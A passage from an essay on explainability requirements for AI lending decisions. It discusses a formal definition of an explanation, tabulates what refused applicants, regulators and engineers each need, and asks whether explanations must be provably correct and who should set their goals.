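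The words that replace "interpretability" can be just as contested, since people disagree about which differences in approval rates amount to discrimination and what it takes to justify a decision. Replacing the term still helps lawyers, because courts have long argued about discrimination and justification and have precedents on both, but very few on interpretability.

A more serious problem is that applicants may not know their purpose until they have an explanation. Someone who has been refused has no reason to suspect the payment record in particular. Once they learn that missed payments were the main reason, they may decide to check the record, challenge the policy or wait a year. A general duty to give reasons is useful because it does not require people to choose a goal first. Krishnan's argument works better for regulators and companies, who usually know what they are looking for,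 and for applicants who have already been given the main reason.

### Making every request complete

Engineers who design systems can't do without requirements, and they may prefer a form to fill in. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four formal definitions of an explanation from research on software. In three of them, an explanation makes something understandable or interpretable to its audience. In the other, it only has to contribute to the audience's understanding. Leue and colleagues adopted this weaker wording, because explaining is often a conversation in which no single message settles the matter. They then combined the definitions into one:

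An explanation is information that contributes to a representative of a target group understanding some matter, in a context and with a goal.

This does not make an explanation the same thing for everyone. It works more like an address, which is incomplete if the street or the town is missing. A request for "an explainable credit model" leaves every line blank. The following table fills in the lines for three people with an interest in the lender's decisions:

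| | Refused applicant | Regulator | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is explained | The refusal of this loan | The lender's decisions over a year | The model's behaviour, including on unusual cases |
| To whom | A typical applicant with no technical training | Supervisory staff who can read statistics | The people who build and maintain the model |
| In what context | After the refusal, while there is time to complain | A confidential inspection | Before release and after each retraining |
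| For what goal | To check the record and contest the decision | To find unlawful or systematic errors | To find and repair faults |
| What would serve | The data used, the main reasons and the result of any corrected case | Approval and error rates by group, and evidence for the main weights | Attributions over many cases, tests and training records |

Changing a single line can change which explanation is suitable. If the applicant's goal were to succeed next time, with the same refusal, person and context, "You would have passed with 14,000 euros more income" would be a better reply than a copy of the payment record. The SHAP report that did not help the applicant earlier would be reasonable to give the engineer.

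Leue and colleagues also separate the system that gives the explanation from the one it is about, and allow each to have its own context. In their example, someone tries to order from a smart coffee machine, gives up, and later learns from a message on their phone that the machine was being cleaned. In lending, the two contexts can be months apart, and the lender may have replaced the model by the time it answers a complaint. A complete request would therefore name the version of the model that made the decision. The separation also matters between organisations. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that the organisation with the legal duty to explain often does not hold the evidence it needs. This is true of a bank that relies on a credit bureau's score, and filling in the form would show the bank what evidence it lacked before a customer complained.

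### Must an explanation be true to count as one?

Leue and colleagues listed nine requirements for explainable systems, including the ability to produce explanations, get them right, and adapt their content and timing to the audience. They then tested the list on two imagined scenes involving a traffic management system. In one, the system advises a commuter in a self-driving car to take another route because of roadworks. In the other, an ambulance driver asks how to get through a junction quickly and safely, and receives a route along with live pictures for checking it. The ambulance driver has to be able to rely on the answer, so the researchers made their definition stricter. The final version defines an explanation as "provably correct" information that "measurably" contributes to understanding.

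This would be a large change for the loan applicant. A lender that sent a convincing but false reason would have given no explanation, and would be in the same legal position as one that ignored the request. Many LIME reports would not count as explanations either, because nobody can prove that their approximations of the network are correct. A counterfactual would count if the lender had run the altered case and kept the result.

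The stricter wording is hard to meet, though. Leue and colleagues think provable correctness is achievable because engineers can derive explanations from correct models of the system, but they acknowledge that models of its surroundings are always simplified. A lender can prove that its network would have approved the applicant with one fewer missed payment, but not that such an applicant would have repaid. The wording also sets no threshold for "measurably", so a letter that helped one reader in twenty might qualify. And "a representative" of the applicants could be someone comfortable with decimals, so the letter might still be useless to applicants who are not.

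The evidence for the proposal is also thin so far. The researchers chose definitions that were already in formal terms and did not search the literature systematically. The two invented traffic scenes were also unlikely to contradict the list. The researchers offer their definitions as a starting point for standards.

Even a well-tested form would leave open who fills it in. Leue and colleagues mention consumer satisfaction and trust as possible goals for the coffee machine's explanations, and these seem harmless there. But if a lender could choose the same goals for its refusal letters, it could meet the requirement with a reassuring letter that discouraged people from complaining. For decisions that people have a right to contest, legislators would have to fill in the goal themselves and leave the lender to work out the rest.
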